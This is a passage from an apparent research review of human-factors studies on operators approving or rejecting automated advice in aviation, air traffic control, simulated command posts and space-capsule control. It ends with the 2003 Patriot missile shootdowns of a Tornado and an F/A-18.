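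Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The researchers varied the time pressure and the design of the display. An earlier paper on the research, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divides the conflicts into two main types:

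- In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or another limit on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is acceptable but the computer carries it out badly. It does less than the pilot expects, or more, or does the task in an undesirable way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so agreed to actions they should have stopped. They did worst on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the computer did more than they expected.

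Some flight management computers do too much when a pilot enters a new landing runway. They delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which calls for a new descent plan. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old limits. A pilot who doesn't notice the deletion will miss an assigned altitude.

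Olson and Sarter traced the missed conflicts to two causes. The first was poor feedback from the automation. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The second was the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do next. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, so a pilot who doesn't expect the altitude limits to disappear has no reason to check whether they are still there.

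Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to notice the data-link system behaving wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet learned enough from flying to make up for it.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. Trust in controllers seems to have made pilots complacent. The effect of distrusting the automation is more surprising, since suspicion should make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about how it behaves. Whatever the reason, making pilots warier of the computer may not make them better at catching its mistakes.

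Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, whereas pilots meet them far less often in normal work. If complacency grows as errors become rarer, pilots could be worse at detecting errors on ordinary flights. On the other hand, the pilots in the simulator knew that a missed error would hurt nobody.

Some bad clearances look normal. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* describes an Alaska Airlines case from September 2017. A fault in an aircraft's communications unit kept an instruction to climb from reaching the crew. On the next flight, after a power reset had corrected the fault, the unit delivered the old message as if it were new, and the crew climbed 1,000 feet. They could not have caught the mistake by checking whether the altitude was plausible, because the only thing wrong with the message was its age. Some aircraft have a latency monitor,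 which can identify late messages and give the crew the information they need to refuse them.

### Entering the clearance by hand

Pilots who receive a clearance by radio usually repeat it to the controller and then enter it into the computer themselves. Each step gives them another chance to notice a mistake. Catching errors this way is called *error trapping*, and it is the main argument for having a person carry out an action as well as select it. The 2000 recommendation to leave the physical act to the air traffic controller rests on this argument, which is also relevant to programmers who approve an AI agent's commands with a single click.

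Olson's study gives some support for error trapping. When the system loaded clearances automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then began to climb, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was carrying out the clearance they had accepted. A pilot setting the new altitude by hand would have been more likely to compare it with the current one.

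In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) started from the idea that pilots understand a clearance better the more often they review it. They tested nine airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, giving them both acceptable and flawed clearances during descents. Some of the flawed clearances led into thunderstorms, and others contained routing errors, such as sending an aircraft bound for runway 33 Left at Baltimore to a navigation point on the approach to runway 28.

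The pilots caught 80 of the 83 clearances into bad weather, so the method of entry made no difference there. They caught only 55% of the routing errors. The rate was 64% with automatic loading and 42% when they typed the clearance in. This difference was not statistically significant, as the comparison included only 52 clearances. The simulator's keypad also differed from the one in the pilots' own aircraft, which may have made typing more distracting than usual. Even so, the result does not support the claim that manual entry improves checking in general.

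Hahn and Hansman concluded that the kind of review matters more than the number of reviews. Typing a route takes time and attention that the pilot could spend checking where it leads. This may also explain why their result conflicts with Olson's. Handling a number draws attention to it, which helps a pilot notice an impossible altitude but does less to help them notice that a correctly typed route leads to the wrong approach.

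Manual entry also creates errors. Olson describes the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Controllers had cleared the crew to a point called Rozo, but the crew entered only the letter R, which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. The crew were in a hurry because they had just accepted an unexpected direct approach, and they took nearly a minute to realise that they were off course.

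Two people can also miss smaller mistakes. *In Flight USA* printed a report from an airline pilot whose aircraft failed to load a revised departure route properly before take-off. The pilot entered the route by hand but forgot to select one part of it, and both pilots missed the mistake when they checked the route together.

Whether manual entry is worthwhile depends on how many errors it catches and how many it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that one clearance in a thousand is flawed and that typing helps pilots catch an extra 20% of the flawed ones. Typing then prevents one error in every 5,000 clearances. If typing mistakes and flawed clearances are equally serious, manual entry improves safety only if pilots make fewer than one unnoticed typing mistake in 5,000 clearances. Manual entry is therefore easier to justify for a single altitude than for a long route with many points to enter.

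Designers can also help pilots check a clearance without making them type it. Hahn and Hansman showed some clearances as lines on the same map as the weather radar. With the map, pilots immediately rejected every clearance that led into a storm. They immediately rejected 52% with text and 56% with voice, and caught most of the rest later. Pilots eventually caught 91% of all flawed clearances with the map, 78% with text and 76% with voice, but these differences could have arisen by chance. The map still made detection faster by showing pilots the consequences of accepting a clearance.

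### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers have often been reluctant to accept computer advice on keeping aircraft apart. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) suggests that a system's reasoning can be hard to follow both because it is hidden and because it differs from the controller's own. One remedy would be to match the advice to how each controller prefers to solve conflicts. For example, the system would suggest turning one aircraft to the right to a controller who usually does that, but not to a colleague who prefers to turn both.

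In a European project called MUFASA, researchers recorded how controllers solved simulated conflicts, and later replayed each controller's own solutions as advice from a computer. When the advice matched their own solution, controllers accepted it more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than when it did not. But TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that they also rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%.

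In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tested three possible explanations for this. Controllers might be prejudiced against computers, they might solve the same problem differently on different days, or the display might not have shown them why the advice made sense.

Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees. In the first week, each faced the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Two aircraft were on paths that crossed at a right angle, and the controllers could change the aircraft's headings and speeds but not their altitudes. Two weeks later, the controllers saw the conflict again with advice, which was sometimes their own earlier solution and sometimes a colleague's different but also acceptable one.

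The controllers were less consistent than the idea of a personal style suggests. Ten of the fourteen solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one measure, such as always turning an aircraft to the right, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft in the same direction. Some of the rejections in the first experiment may have come from this normal variation, since someone who would not repeat a solution exactly has little reason to accept an exact copy of it every time.

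To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers in some runs that the advice came from another controller, and in others that it came from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers viewed the human source more favourably. But the researchers lost part of one participant's data to technical problems, so most of this comparison is based on four people.

The trainees tested two displays, one showing which headings would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing this for all its possible speeds. Trainees thought the fuller display helped them understand why the computer had suggested a solution. But neither the display nor matching the solution to the controller's own style had much effect on what happened in the simulations. The follow-up does not confirm the clearer benefits found in the first experiment, though a sample this small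 could easily miss a moderate effect.

The rejections were also less harmful than they sound. In the follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for something they preferred. A controller who rejected a suggested right turn and safely slowed an aircraft instead had wasted some effort but made no mistake. Such rejections do not add to *f*, the rate of harmful rejections in the first section's formula. Rejections become harmful when time is short or the controller's alternative is unsafe.

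A system that matches its advice to the controller will confirm any bad habits it copies. It is also less likely to draw attention to something the controller overlooked, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Westin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which good explanations increased trust but concealed the automation's errors. Designers who measure only how often controllers accept advice could mistake increased trust for an improvement in the system.

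Controllers also have good reason to reject a computer's advice if it misses conflicts. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) studied an aid for detecting conflicts. With a reliable aid, controllers found conflicts sooner and more often than they did alone. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly, and they were more confident that they could manage without it than they had been with the reliable one. Performance tended to be slightly worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

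### Waiting for an exception

If people asked for consent sometimes approve carelessly and sometimes refuse unnecessarily, a designer might prefer to let the system run and call a person only when something goes wrong. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a similar arrangement called *free flight*. Pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would become traffic managers who intervened only in exceptional situations. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined what that job would require.

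Because the system did not yet exist, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in it. They gathered four working controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher around a picture of a future radar screen. The participants had studied mock pages from future handbooks and had to solve each problem under the rules in those pages. In the incident Dekker and Woods describe most fully, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. Its crew had just reported starting a climb, and nobody knew how high it would go, or whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

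One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft at once and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that they would suddenly be responsible for many aircraft, in "a mad scramble", and that the wide spacing might waste airspace. The group then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would have no time to deal with the messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft would mix two sets of rules in the same airspace and could push aircraft together. A general warning was not much use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since "we don't have all the parameters".

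The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take away from the pilots, and each decision affected the others. Dekker and Woods call the resulting dilemma a double bind. An early intervention had to cover many aircraft because it was unclear which ones the problem would affect, so it was hard to justify and created a lot of work. If the controllers waited for better evidence, the situation was already getting worse, and they had less time and could give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft.

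A computer can warn a controller when aircraft come too close or an area becomes too crowded, but this does not remove the problem, because a designer has to choose the threshold. A low threshold sets off the alarm before the controller can tell whether intervention is necessary, while a high one leaves the controller to take over in the middle of an emergency. The alarm also doesn't show whether the pilots are already dealing with the situation, in which case two aircraft on converging paths may be no cause for concern. Dekker and Woods therefore distinguish an *anomaly*, which is a disturbance in the traffic, from an *exception*, which is a disturbance that the people or machines in charge are not handling well. Computers can detect anomalies much more easily than exceptions.

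Experience may not solve the problem either. A controller who intervenes early and successfully cannot tell whether the danger was real, and may wait longer next time. After a near miss, the controller may go back to intervening too early. Dekker and Woods propose that the automation report how hard it is working to keep the situation under control, before it reaches its limit. The controller could then ask about the difficulty and step in gradually. Controllers in the study also suggested telling aircraft which area to avoid, which takes less work than giving each one a new route.

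The study is better suited to finding problems than to measuring how common they are. Only four controllers took part, and the researchers chose incidents to strain the proposed system. The radar picture did not move and there was no strict time limit, so the controllers had more time to think than they would at work. The researchers also did not compare the proposed system with current methods, under which a silent aircraft would cause trouble too. Dekker and Woods believe training cannot remove the dilemma, but they did not test controllers who had practised the new role.

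They do cite a real case of similar difficulty. A 1976 report on steel plants found that operators often let problems grow because they could not tell how their own intervention would interfere with the automatic corrections. Management by consent avoids part of this difficulty because it requests a decision before the action starts.

### How European aviation rules class AI assistance

European regulators are now deciding how to treat AI in this kind of work. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal offers guidance on making AI trustworthy, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also covers human factors, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in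 aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

EASA's framework classifies systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person or extends what the person can do. Level 2 covers cooperation between people and AI, also called human-AI teaming, and includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. These levels are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten. EASA's Level 2 includes systems with much more authority than level 2 on the older scale, where the computer only lists the options.

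In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA lists assistance for controllers among the uses of AI that the industry is exploring. France's civil aviation university and Airbus Defence and Space have tested a digital assistant that helps controllers resolve conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

An assistant that suggests a climb and leaves the decision to the controller fits Level 1. If the same assistant chose the climb while the controller watched, it would fit Level 2. The controller would then have to recognise a bad decision early enough to change it, which is the problem Dekker and Woods described.

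## A simulated command post where the advice is sometimes wrong

A computer can set out the facts, rank the options or name a single choice, and which of these it does may affect whether people notice a bad proposal. To compare these forms fairly, researchers have to control when the computer is wrong, which is hardly possible in real operations. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman did so in 2007 in a simulated army command post with 18 participants.

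### The same choice in four forms

Participants looked at a map showing enemy units, friendly battalions, friendly artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to attack it. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) reused this task and explain its rules in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. An enemy unit was more dangerous the closer it was to the headquarters. Only artillery could attack, at a range of up to 20 km. The artillery unit closest to the enemy had priority, and if two were equally close, the participant had to pick the one nearer the headquarters. Their version had three enemy units and six artillery units, making 18 possible pairs, and gave participants ten seconds to choose one.

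*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which the computer helped in four different ways.

| Form of help | What the participant saw | What the computer had judged |
|---|---|---|
| Information support | Possible pairs, with data such as the distance between the units | Nothing about which pair was best |
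| Low decision support | All possible pairs, in order of priority | The order |
| Medium decision support | The top three pairs | Which three were best |
| High decision support | One pair | Which one was best |

The three forms of decision support roughly match levels 2, 3 and 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the participant always made the choice. The computer's advice was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

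When the advice was right, participants chose more accurately with the computer's help. Decision support helped more than information support, and it helped most when the computer named a single pair. It also made decisions significantly faster, which matters to an army that wants to attack a target before it moves.

When the advice was 80% reliable overall, wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy with all three forms of decision support but not with information support. At 60% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy with both kinds of support, and the difference between them was smaller.

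Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the harm at 80% to overreliance, which grows as mistakes become rarer. Participants with information support also had to judge each pair for themselves, so they were less exposed to mistakes in the computer's judgement. Those who received a recommendation may have stopped looking for alternatives.

This explains less well why information support also failed at 60%. Perhaps participants who saw so many errors no longer knew which parts of the display to believe, and had little time to find out in ten seconds.

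The ranked list hid none of the options and still misled people. Johnson and colleagues' complaint about the ten levels was that a computer gains power by filtering what the operator sees. Here the computer influenced the choice just by putting the options in order. However, the information list had no order and also gave the distances, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference protected people. Testing a ranked list with the distances beside each pair would have helped to separate the two effects.

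Which kind of support is better overall depends on how often the advice is right. Let *g* be the accuracy that decision support adds, compared with information support, when the advice is right. Let *h* be the accuracy it loses by the same comparison when the advice is wrong. At reliability *r*, decision support gives more correct choices if

*rg* > (1 − *r*)*h*.

This holds as long as *h* is less than four times *g* at 80% reliability, or less than nineteen times *g* at 95%. More reliable advice therefore favours decision support. But *h* was larger at 80% than at 60%, so a designer can't assume it will stay the same as the system improves. Attacking the wrong unit may also be far worse than attacking the right one a few seconds late.

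### When the combination did better than either alone

The 2012 experiment shows the size of these effects more clearly. One hundred young adults made 50 decisions without help, then 50 with advice that was always right, then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time. The computer recommended a single pair, and participants could press a button to see the distances the recommendation was based on.

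On average, participants chose correctly 83% of the time without help, 94% with perfect advice and 89% with imperfect advice. Someone who always followed the imperfect advice would have scored 80%. The participants and the computer together therefore did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their review that such complementarity is rare in decision tasks. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone worked without help first and had made 100 decisions before the imperfect advice began.

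Wrong advice still did harm. Even when the advice was perfect, participants made the wrong choice or ran out of time in about 6% of trials. If they failed equally often when given good advice in the last part, the first section's formula implies that they chose correctly in about 69% of the trials with bad advice, compared with 83% with no advice.

Parasuraman and colleagues chose their participants by genotype, to compare two variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and noradrenaline in the brain. The two groups did equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, one group was faster and more accurate. By the same calculation, its accuracy was about 74%, compared with 64% for the other. Links between single genes and complex behaviour have often failed to hold up in later studies, so an army should not select its officers by genotype. The group that coped better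 also pressed the button to check the advice more often, which is a more practical finding.

### Data, diagnoses and recommendations

Rovira and colleagues were following up a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury, in which people doing an air-defence task had to identify targets and decide whether to engage them. The computer gave them either information about a target's status or a recommendation about what it was. Both kinds of help were sometimes wrong, at a single fixed level of reliability, and the mistakes did more damage when the computer made recommendations. Their 2007 experiment showed that the same pattern held for several forms of recommendation, and that it depended on how often the advice was wrong.

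*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which professional pilots showed a similar pattern. The pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions, where ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, and the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot normally recovers from a stalled wing by lowering the nose, but from a stalled tailplane by pulling back on the controls.

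One display showed the pilots where the ice was and left them to decide what to do. The other also recommended a response. When the information was accurate, pilots responded correctly considerably more often with either display than with none. When it was inaccurate, they did worse with either display than with none, and worst with the one that recommended a response. Many pilots followed bad advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

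In this experiment, leaving out the recommendation reduced the harm but did not prevent it, possibly because the simpler display still gave a diagnosis, that the tailplane was iced. When that diagnosis was wrong, a pilot who believed it would choose the wrong remedy even without a recommendation. Researchers class both this display and the command post's information list as support for analysis, but the list gave distances and left participants to draw their own conclusions, which is much more of the thinking.

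### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues tested what happens when people receive the same diagnosis but different amounts of further help. They trained 56 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature steady until one of nine faults occurred. The student then had to identify the fault, order a repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. The student also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

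The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and each of the others had a different aid:

- The *diagnosis aid* named the fault.
- The *advice aid* named the fault and listed what to do about it.
- The *execution aid* did the same, and carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them. This corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale.

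Each of the three aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A check meant clicking on two to four readings and, for the most complicated faults, also adjusting the system to see how it reacted.

The aids worked well while their advice was right. Students with an aid identified almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. Students with the execution aid ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for users of the other two aids. Execution-aid users also kept the oxygen level within its limits for more of the time.

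When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed that fault. The amount of automation made no clear difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the diagnosis aid, seven from the advice aid and five from the execution aid. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The similar counts would also make sense if the harm came from the diagnosis, which was identical in all three aids.

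Even with this failure, the aids were worth having if all errors count equally. Over the 19 faults, students with aids were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without them. Accepting every diagnosis the computer gave would have been right 95% of the time. As in the 2012 command task, the person and computer together did better than either alone.

Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

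They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the execution aid. The last diagnosis was wrong, and as soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of these had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. The remaining student had understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

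A designer who records which data an operator opens will therefore overestimate how much the operator has checked. Requiring people to press a button or open a page before they can approve something has the same problem. It can make them look at the evidence, but if they expect it to agree with the computer, they may see agreement that isn't there.

### The effect of having seen a failure

The second experiment also tested whether experience with the aid makes people careless. Half of the students had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

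But the students' behaviour supports it. Those who had seen an early failure later checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered as it got later faults right, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. This suggests an inexpensive way to train operators, which is to let them see a few realistic mistakes before they start relying on a system. A warning alone did much less, since every student had received one.

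A longer run of good advice did not make students more careless. Of those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after twenty. This counts against the idea that complacency grows steadily with each success. But the longest sessions lasted about two hours, while a plant operator may work with the same system for years without seeing it fail.

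Students became less thorough when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they completed nearly 98% of the necessary steps for faults they could check with two readings, and 91% for the most complicated faults. Users of the execution aid skipped the most steps on these, mainly the adjustments needed to tell two similar faults apart. They were also the only group whose manual control of the system did not improve during the experiment. Their ability to identify faults did not suffer, perhaps because they kept checking diagnoses throughout.

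### Combining the experiments

In their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues counted a design as more automated if it did more within the same stage of the work, or if it also helped with a later stage, such as selecting an action rather than only analysing information. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by automation and by results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

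Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the designs two at a time. In its simplest form,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 means results improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means they got worse with every increase. The average was 0.51 for routine performance on the main task and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the work by hand. More automation thus tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen it after it failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

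The contrast was stronger in the six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for selecting an action. Their averages were 0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the computer takes over some of the choice. They advise designers to keep anyone who may have to take over involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

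The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. The combined analysis also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which makes it hard to tell whether a tie reflects a small effect or a small experiment.

The result is also hard to apply to decision-stage control because an operator can hardly miss a breakdown, in which the computer stops helping, whereas wrong advice looks the same as right advice. Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes caused by wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, and the average for awareness was only −0.29, which just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their analysis is therefore better evidence about people who have to take over than about people who receive a bad recommendation. The experiments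 by Rovira and by Sarter and Schroeder give more direct evidence about bad recommendations.

Individual experiments also disagree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on many ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. People were more aware of the situation, and had less work to do, when the computer selected the option. They did significantly worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone, so a longer list with options from both may not lead to better decisions.

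### Expert operators in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning criticised the meta-analysis for relying mostly on students. In their early results from nuclear plant operators, situation awareness improved as the automation of the operating procedures increased through four levels, contrary to the expected loss. The effect was large, accounting for about 30% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Three other experiments with non-students found no relation between automation and awareness.

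Jamieson and Skraaning then directly tested the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They did not find the effect when expert operators carried out realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear plant.

Several of the people behind the 2014 analysis disputed this conclusion. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the study found no effect, but argue that it did not test for one fairly. They say the design of the simulation, the measures and the results all limit what the study can prove.

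This is a reasonable distinction. Simulator time and licensed operators are scarce, so such studies tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. A test of failures also has to include failures that become harder to handle as automation increases. If the operators get a clear alarm and have a written procedure, the amount of automation beforehand may hardly matter. To show that an effect is absent or too small to care about, researchers need to calculate how large an effect the data can rule out.

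The same standard also applies to Wickens and Onnasch, who want designers to use the lumberjack effect in places such as control rooms, although most of the evidence for it comes from students. Experts may be different. They know the equipment well enough to recognise an odd reading, they usually work in teams, and automation may leave them more time to follow what is happening.

Sarter and Schroeder's pilots are an important exception: they were professionals in a realistic simulator, and bad advice still misled them. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison of the studies lists a benefit in routine performance for that experiment but has no entry for the harm done by wrong information. Expertise may help people recover from a breakdown without protecting them from advice that is plausible but wrong. The nuclear studies give little reason to think that trained operators can safely skip the evidence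 behind a recommendation.

### Giving the operator the data and the time to use it

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo see the command-post experiment as support for the 2000 paper's rule that the computer should leave risky decisions to a person. They attribute much of the benefit of information support to the fact that it keeps the raw data visible. Even the US Army's THAAD missile defence system, which largely automates the selection of a response, leaves a person to carry it out.

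The other experiments make this rule more specific. Sarter and Schroeder's display made no recommendation but still misled pilots with a wrong diagnosis, so the operator needs the readings behind a diagnosis as well. Manzey's students could open those readings with one click, but many did not take them in. Showing each actual reading next to the value expected if the diagnosis was right would probably have helped. A student who had to compare two different numbers for the nitrogen flow would have been less likely to remember the flow as normal.

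The data also have to cover the options that the computer rejected. In the 2012 command task, the button showed distances only for the recommended pair. A participant could use it to confirm that the artillery was within 20 km of the enemy, but had to judge by eye from the map whether another artillery unit was closer.

This kind of checking takes time. To be sure that the recommended pair was the best of 18, a participant might have to compare it with the other 17. At half a second each, that would take 8.5 of the ten seconds allowed. People can rule out many pairs at a glance, and a good display could help by drawing a 20 km circle around each enemy unit. But a person who examines every pair gains little from the recommendation and loses much of the speed that made decision support attractive.

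A designer can estimate the problem before building anything by timing how long trained operators need to find a planted error with the data in front of them. If they need thirty seconds and the situation allows ten, adding more data to the screen will not help. The designer then has to find a quicker check, start the decision earlier, or accept that the operator will mostly be approving the computer's choices.

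## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system sometimes had about as little time to decide as the participants in the command-post experiments. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire at those that appear hostile. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members on the two aircraft.

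How much a person decides depends on which of Patriot's two modes is in use, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *semi-automatic* mode, or management by consent, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In *automatic* mode, or management by exception, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

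### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and launched. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, gives these details.

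As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft didn't answer the identification query because its identification equipment had failed, probably from a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

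The crew had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought having those codes would have made the accident less likely, although that signal would presumably have failed too if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power.

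Even the query the crew did send added little, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile when it classified the target.

The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counted from a later moment. A short delay might have saved the aircraft, since the board believed the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

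The British summary says the crew launched the missile but does not give the firing mode. Hawley implies that the mode was automatic, in which case the crew may only have let the launch go ahead. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. Hawley says they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, so the order to ready a launcher became the last human step before a launch.

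On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and then a second reported that it was the target. The matching reports made the crews and their command centre increasingly confident that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

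The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the system then fired by itself. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the rush, what the order would do.

Other accounts differ. According to The Washington Post, Central Command's investigation found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a version of the same findings closer to Hawley's, in which the centre violated procedures when it ordered the battery to "launch status", and two missiles were launched.

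The crew had only seconds to act. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation based on unnamed Army sources, reports that they could have pressed a button to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone checked. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not reconstruct the events exactly.

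The check might not have helped. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor then searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If he is right, the speed on the screen may have looked like a missile's. But if the crews mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, as Central Command concluded, its speed should have shown them that it wasn't one.

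An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command later said that nobody would be disciplined. The pilot's father told reporters that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw the launch. To abort them, someone would have had to realise within that time that the system had fired and that the target was friendly.

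### What the human decision added

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had almost no way to tell that the computer was wrong. In the first section's formula, *c*, the share of wrong advice that the operator corrects, was probably close to zero. A formal right to refuse does little good under those conditions, even if the operator has a full minute to decide.

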